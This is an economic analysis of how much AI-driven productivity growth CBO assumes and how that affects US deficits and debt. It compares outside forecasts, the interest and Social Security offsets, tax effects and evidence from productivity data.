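According to Huxiu's digest, a change of 0.1 points in annual productivity growth alters ten-year deficits by about $300 billion. That is about a quarter less than the simple revenue estimate of $410 billion and in line with CBO's tests of its budget projections. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (April 2026) presents four scenarios with less favorable economic conditions than the agency's forecast. Each one, taken alone, added between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits from 2027 to 2036. CBO projects total deficits of $24.4 trillion for that period, so even the largest increase is less than 2 percent of the total.

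In practice, economic conditions rarely change one at a time. When productivity grows faster, companies expect higher returns on new investments and will pay more to borrow. People who expect higher incomes may also save less. CBO projects that interest rates will stay above their average of the past decade throughout the projection period, partly because of faster productivity growth and higher federal debt.

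Federal debt is so large that even a small increase in interest rates is expensive. If the government paid 0.15 percentage points more on all $56.2 trillion of its debt in 2036, it would owe about $84 billion more in interest, enough to offset the revenue from AI that year. Interest costs would take time to rise that much, because the government pays the new rate only on new borrowing and on old debt that it refinances.

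CBO's analysis of the 2025 reconciliation act shows how large the interest effect can be. According to AEI, faster growth under the act lowers ten-year deficits by $280 billion, but higher interest rates add $405 billion. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the act raises interest rates partly by increasing federal borrowing, which a productivity gain in private business does not require.

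Investment in AI can raise interest rates before it raises productivity. In August 2026, the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* found that spending on data centers was pushing rates up, although lower housing investment was offsetting the effect for now. According to Lawder and Cowan, the Trump administration has used the expected productivity gains to argue for lower rates. Productivity growth can lower rates for a while if it reduces inflation, since the Federal Reserve then has less reason to keep them high. CBO instead projects that the rate on 10-year Treasury notes will rise from 4.1 percent in 2026 to an average of 4.4 percent in 2031–2036.

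Higher Social Security spending offsets another part of the gain, because a new retiree's benefits are linked to average wages in the economy. CBO projects that the program will spend $2,747 billion in 2036. If benefits eventually rose by 1 percent along with wages, they would add about $27 billion at that year's level of spending. The increase in 2036 itself would be much smaller, since most people receiving benefits then will have retired before wages had risen by the full amount. Interest is therefore probably the larger offset for the first ten years.

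### Swagel's remarks in October 2026

CBO Director Phillip Swagel discussed both offsets at a Minneapolis Fed conference in October 2026. He said growth would help the budget but was unlikely to stabilize the debt without changes in taxes or spending (Ma 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*).

Neel Kashkari, the president of the Minneapolis Fed, asked whether AI could greatly speed up growth. Swagel replied that CBO had detected an increase in TFP. He said its next forecasts, due early in 2027, would incorporate its views on AI and show stronger growth. The February 2026 forecast already included an AI effect, so the new figure will revise it. If CBO tripled that effect to 0.3 percentage points and changed nothing else, average growth would rise from 1.8 to 2 percent.

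Rising TFP can affect the forecast even if AI did not cause it. Under the method in Betz's slides, a year in which TFP grows by 1 point more than usual raises a simple 25-year average by 0.04 points. If AI did cause part of the recent increase, CBO will have to avoid counting that part twice, once in the average and again as a separate addition. So far, AI's part in the increase seems minor. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), attributes the recent pickup mainly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* is similarly doubtful about AI's role.

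Kashkari also asked how fast the economy would have to grow to stabilize the debt. Swagel warned that he was doing the arithmetic on the spot, but estimated nominal growth of 7 to 8 percent, or real growth of 5 to 6 percent, assuming interest rates of 4 to 5 percent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had given a much lower figure in September: "With 3% growth, we grow our way out of this." The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) also projects 3 percent a year over its 11-year budget period. Ma gives the Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate as an average of 3.5 to 4 percent over a decade.

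| | Real growth said to stabilize debt | Points above CBO's 1.8 percent | Multiple of the 0.1-point AI boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent | 3 percent | 1.2 | 12 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 3.5 to 4 percent | 1.7 to 2.2 | 17 to 22 |
| Swagel | 5 to 6 percent | 3.2 to 4.2 | 32 to 42 |

Much of the disagreement can come from the assumed interest rate. Federal debt grows each year by the interest on it plus the primary deficit, which is the deficit without interest. The debt-to-GDP ratio stays level if GDP grows at the same rate as the debt:

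nominal growth needed ≈ average interest rate + (primary deficit ÷ debt)

In 2026 the primary deficit is 2.6 percent of GDP and debt is about 100 percent. With Swagel's interest rates, the formula gives nominal growth of 6.6 to 7.6 percent. Subtracting 2 percent for inflation leaves real growth of 4.6 to 5.6 percent, a little below his estimate. But the government's net interest costs in 2026 are only about 3.3 percent of its debt, because much of the debt was borrowed when rates were lower. At that rate, the formula gives real growth of about 4 percent, the top of the Penn Wharton range.

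The formula holds the primary deficit constant, but faster growth would shrink it. If the economy grew by 3 percent a year instead of 1.8 for ten years, GDP in 2036 would be about 12 percent larger than CBO projects. If revenue also stayed at 17.8 percent of GDP and spending other than interest stayed at the $9.3 trillion in CBO's baseline, the primary deficit would disappear. Growth of 3 percent would then be enough to stabilize the debt by 2036, provided interest rates did not rise much. Bessent's figure can work on those assumptions, but they require that Congress not spend the additional revenue and that Social Security benefits not rise with wages.

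## Outside models and data: is CBO's figure too low or too high?

Bessent's 3 percent and CBO's 1.8 percent both describe growth in the whole economy. Economists' estimates of AI's contribution alone range even more widely, from less than 0.1 to more than 2 percentage points a year.

Some of the outside forecasts are for TFP and others are for GDP, so they are hard to compare. According to Dynan and colleagues, CBO's 0.1 points refers to annual TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector, which makes up about three-quarters of the economy. The direct effect on GDP growth is therefore about 0.075 points. But higher productivity also makes new equipment more profitable, so companies buy more of it. Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.5 points of TFP growth would raise GDP by about 5 percent after a decade. An extra 0.1 points, a fifth as much, would therefore raise GDP by about 1 percent,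 which matches the gain in CBO's projections.

### One formula, two answers

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, and Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula, a fuller version of the task formula introduced earlier:

gain in TFP over ten years ≈ E × P × C × L

E is the share of GDP from exposed tasks, which AI could do or greatly speed up. P is the share of those tasks in which AI is profitable, C the saving in labor costs, and L labor's share of the tasks' value. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs:

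| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| E, exposed share of GDP | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| P, profitable share of exposed tasks | 23 percent | 50 percent |
| C, saving in labor costs | 27 percent | 40 percent |
| L, labor's share | 53.5 percent | 57 percent |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

None of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is more than three times Acemoglu's, but their product is ten times as large. Changing only Acemoglu's exposed share to 60 percent would raise his ten-year gain from 0.66 to 2 percent. Changing the profitable share as well would raise it to 4.3 percent.

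Acemoglu's exposed share comes from a study that rated individual tasks. Aghion and Bunel prefer a study that rated the abilities each job requires. That approach probably gives a higher share because a job can depend on an ability that AI has, such as reading, even if AI can't do the job's main tasks.

Acemoglu takes the profitable share from research on computer vision, which found that AI was worth its cost in 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel object that using this figure for a decade assumes that AI's cost stays constant. If computing costs keep falling by 22 percent a year, the same research implies a share of about 50 percent after ten years. This is their strongest point, since few people expect AI to stop getting cheaper.

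The estimates of labor cost savings come from workplace experiments. Acemoglu averages the customer-service study with an experiment on professional writing. Aghion and Bunel add an experiment in which programmers worked 56 percent faster, which Acemoglu left out because the task was so narrow. They also use the 25 percent gain that customer-service agents reached after a few months, rather than the 14 percent gain in the first month.

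Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, depending on which studies they use. They also estimated the gain without the formula, by comparing AI with earlier technologies. If AI matches the digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s in the United States, it will add about 0.8 points a year, and if it matches electricity in Europe in the 1920s, about 1.3 points. Electricity took around thirty years to raise productivity, because factories had to replace the central shaft that drove all their machines before they could rearrange the work. CBO could not add the full 0.8 points to its baseline, because its 25-year average of TFP growth already includes part of the digital boom.

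### Where CBO's figure falls

In its September 2025 estimate, the Penn Wharton Budget Model used the same task ratings as Acemoglu but found 40 percent of labor income exposed, twice Acemoglu's share. The share was larger because Penn Wharton counted tasks in which AI could do at least 50 percent of the work, while Acemoglu's threshold was 90 percent. Penn Wharton kept the assumption that AI would be profitable in 23 percent of exposed tasks, so AI affects just under 10 percent of GDP at first. It also assumed savings of 25 percent that slowly rise to 40 percent.

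Penn Wharton projects that AI's boost to TFP growth will rise from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to 0.09 points in 2027 and peak at about 0.2 points in 2032. The boost would fade once most businesses that can profit from AI have adopted it. By 2035, GDP would be 1.5 percent higher than it would have been without AI.

Other estimates are higher. *Miracle or Myth?*, a 2024 OECD working paper, puts the gain in annual TFP growth from AI at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an institute of the AI company Anthropic, models modest, substantial and extreme change by 2030 without saying how likely each is. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

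| Forecast | Added TFP growth, points a year | Cumulative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | GDP 1.1 to 1.6 percent after ten years |
| CBO | 0.1, nonfarm business only | GDP about 1 percent by 2036 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.12 | GDP 1.6 percent by 2030 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | about 0.15 on average | GDP 1.5 percent by 2035 |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | 0.25 to 0.6 | TFP about 2.5 to 6 percent over ten years |
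| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 0.51 | GDP 8.3 percent by 2030 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | TFP 6.8 percent after ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 2.1 | GDP 32 percent by 2030 |

CBO's figure is near the low end of outside estimates and practically the same as Acemoglu's. It is slightly higher than his for TFP and slightly lower for GDP. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his GDP estimate as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years.

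The Trump administration expects much faster growth than CBO does, but it has not published a separate figure for AI. According to Lawder and Cowan, officials projected growth of 3 to 4 percent for 2026, while CBO expected 2.2 percent. AI alone would have to contribute about 1.3 percentage points for growth to reach the 3 percent a year in the White House budget. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, in which each group's median forecast was lower, at 2.5 percent growth a year.

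### What a boom would do for the deficit

In the Brookings working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) simulated how a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity would affect the budget over ten years. They considered a traditional boom with broad gains, one that disrupts the labor market, one that mainly improves health, and a combination of all three. In the traditional boom, the annual deficit falls from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent.

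Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, gives the reduction as $2.2 trillion by 2036. This is the change in that year's deficit, not a ten-year total. CBO projects a 2036 deficit of about $3.1 trillion, so the reduction would leave $0.9 trillion, or about 2 percent of that year's GDP.

Harris and colleagues then considered the possible costs of an AI boom. Better medicine could add 3 million people of retirement age by 2036, all of them eligible for Social Security and Medicare. About 6 million fewer people might be working. Higher interest rates could cost about $60 billion by 2036, and an arms race could add more than $350 billion to defense spending over the decade. Income would also shift toward capital, which the government taxes less than labor. Pringle (2026), in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way*, reports that these effects cancel between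 half and two-thirds of the improvement, which would leave a reduction of roughly $0.7 to $1.1 trillion in 2036.

Even the smaller amount requires far more growth than CBO expects from AI. Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, calculates that an extra percentage point of productivity growth every year would bring in $834 billion in 2036. That is ten times the $83 billion that CBO's 0.1 points would be worth at average tax rates. Riedl allows $240 billion for higher interest costs, four times as much as Harris and colleagues, and another $250 billion for displaced workers. After some savings elsewhere, the net gain is about $600 billion. Riedl estimates that balancing the budget would take productivity growth of about 5.5 percent a year.

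### The same growth, different revenue

Dynan and colleagues project federal debt over 30 years. CBO projects that debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent by 2056. In each of their scenarios, AI adds to growth beyond the 0.1 percentage points already in CBO's projections.

If AI adds 0.5 points a year to TFP growth and all incomes rise in proportion, debt in 2056 would be 39 percentage points lower, at about 136 percent of GDP. If the same growth benefits only the top fifth of households, debt would be 49 points lower, because these households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for all households.

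Dynan and colleagues also consider what happens if about 3 million people have lost their jobs at any given time. Debt is still 49 points lower, but only because they assume that other workers make up the lost labor. They also leave out the additional benefits that people without work would receive.

In their most drastic scenario, AI adds a full percentage point to TFP growth, 6 percent of workers lose their jobs permanently, and all the new income goes to owners of capital. GDP is 35 percent higher after 30 years, compared with 16 percent when AI adds half a point. Yet debt is again only 49 points lower. If top earners received some of the gain as wages, debt would be 94 points lower.

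Tax rates explain the difference. An extra $100 of income raises $20.60 in tax if it is spread across all households, and $25.90 if it goes to the top fifth in their usual mix of wages and capital income. If the top fifth receives it entirely as capital income, Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government collects about $15.

Dynan and colleagues apply a 10 percent tax rate to new investments that earn just enough to cover their financing costs. Larger profits face the 21 percent corporate tax, and then shareholders pay tax on their gains. The estimated rate for this second tax is only 9 percent because shareholders can delay selling or leave the shares to heirs, which makes the combined rate 28 percent. Dynan and colleagues assume that half of the new capital income falls into each group, for an average of 19 percent, and subtract 4 points for tax evasion. The result depends heavily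 on that even split, and nobody knows how much of the profit from AI will exceed the cost of financing it.

Greater inequality can therefore raise federal revenue if high earners receive much of their income as wages, but a shift of income from wages to capital reduces revenue. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn 2026) finds a similar limit over a shorter period. In its rapid-growth scenario, GDP grows 3.3 percent a year but labor's share of income falls. Revenue in 2030 is up to $216 billion higher. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) compares that gain with the $2.2 trillion deficit that CBO projects for 2030, which coincidentally equals the reduction in the Brookings paper.

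In the scenario in which all incomes rise together, Dynan and colleagues attribute 30 points of the 39-point improvement in debt to spending that grows more slowly than the economy and only 2 points to higher revenue relative to GDP. The remaining 7 points come from existing debt, which shrinks relative to a larger economy even after higher interest costs. Current law holds down some of this spending, since people who have already retired get Social Security increases tied to prices, not wages. Congress would also have to let spending on the programs it funds each year fall from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056. It has kept that share roughly stable in recent decades, so Dynan and colleagues warn that part of the improvement may be illusory.

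### Is AI in the productivity data yet?

US labor productivity grew about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown 2.4 percent a year since 2022. Philip Luck of CSIS argues that most of this speedup reflects how employers adjusted after the pandemic. Many companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. They later added hours more slowly while output grew at its old pace, so output per hour grew faster.

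During the internet boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3 percent a year to 5 percent. Luck also cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of using workers and equipment more intensively. By that measure, TFP grew only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, while labor productivity grew about 2.5 percent.

Luck then compared industries. If AI were responsible, the industries most exposed to it should have made the largest gains. None of six measures of exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, predicted where productivity sped up through 2024 or where growth in hours slowed after 2022. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept through 2021 did predict the slowdown in hours.

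This is good evidence that AI did not cause the increase up to 2024, but it has little bearing on CBO's assumption, which concerns the years from 2026 on. Penn Wharton puts AI's contribution in 2025 at 0.01 points, and a comparison of whole industries could not detect an effect that small.

Luck estimates that federal borrowing would rise by $2.2 trillion over ten years if the part of the productivity gain that came from labor adjustment disappeared entirely, and by $1.1 trillion if half of it disappeared. At CBO's rate of about $300 billion for each 0.1-percentage-point shortfall in productivity growth, $2.2 trillion corresponds to growth about 0.7 points below the forecast.

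CBO's forecast probably does not contain an error that large. Its allowance for AI is worth only about $300 billion. Three years of productivity growth 1.1 percentage points above normal would raise a simple 25-year average by 0.13 points, which is worth another $400 billion. The two amounts total about a third of Luck's figure. CBO uses a weighted average, so the total could be higher if recent years count for more.

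Carollo and colleagues, who completed most of their analysis in June 2026, also found that AI has had little effect on productivity so far. Its effects on jobs were small and somewhat mixed, with some evidence of an impact on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. They still consider large and lasting productivity gains likely and think most of the labor market change is still to come.

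Others already see a larger effect. Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (March 2026) that a large upward revision to the national data showed signs of gains from AI. Pringle cites a Centre for Economic Policy Research study that used companies' revenues and employment to derive a 1.8 percent gain in labor productivity for 2026. That would be most of the recent growth in US productivity, which is hard to reconcile with Luck's industry comparison. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that measured gains at US companies still lag behind those their executives perceive.

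### From freelance projects to national output

Productivity data describe work that people did with earlier AI systems, and CBO closed its forecast on 3 December 2025. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its newest model scored 41.3 percent.

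An example with invented costs shows why such a rise matters to businesses. Suppose a freelancer charges $100 for a project, and an AI attempt, including a careful check of the result, costs $25. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer. With a success rate of 2.5 percent, the average cost is $122.50, so trying AI first loses money. At 41.3 percent, the average cost falls to $83.70. Trying AI first saves money once it succeeds more than a quarter of the time, and a benchmark score can pass that point within a year.

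The gain to the whole economy is much smaller. If projects of this kind accounted for 5 percent of GDP and every client saved 16 percent, the formula with a labor share of 57 percent would give a TFP gain of about 0.5 percent. Even this figure assumes that everyone adopts AI. Freelance projects also have a clear brief and a finished product to inspect, unlike much of the work inside a company.

Tasks that AI doesn't speed up can also limit the gain. Korinek and colleagues assume that the economy's tasks complement each other, so cheaper output from one task adds less if the others don't speed up. An architect who finishes drawings in half the time does not get houses built much sooner if builders are scarce. Korinek and colleagues also find that AI's help with research adds little by 2030, partly because physical experiments still take time. However, they leave out some ways better AI could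 speed up its own development.

A sixteenfold increase in a benchmark score therefore does not justify raising CBO's figure sixteenfold, but it weakens the case for the lowest forecasts, which rely on experiments with much less capable systems and on a 23 percent share of profitable tasks taken from computer vision research. CBO's 0.1 percentage points now looks more likely to be too low than too high. If the Penn Wharton Budget Model replaced that 23 percent with Aghion and Bunel's 50 percent and changed nothing else, its gain for 2035 would rise from 1.5 to about 3.3 percent, more than three times what CBO expects by 2036.
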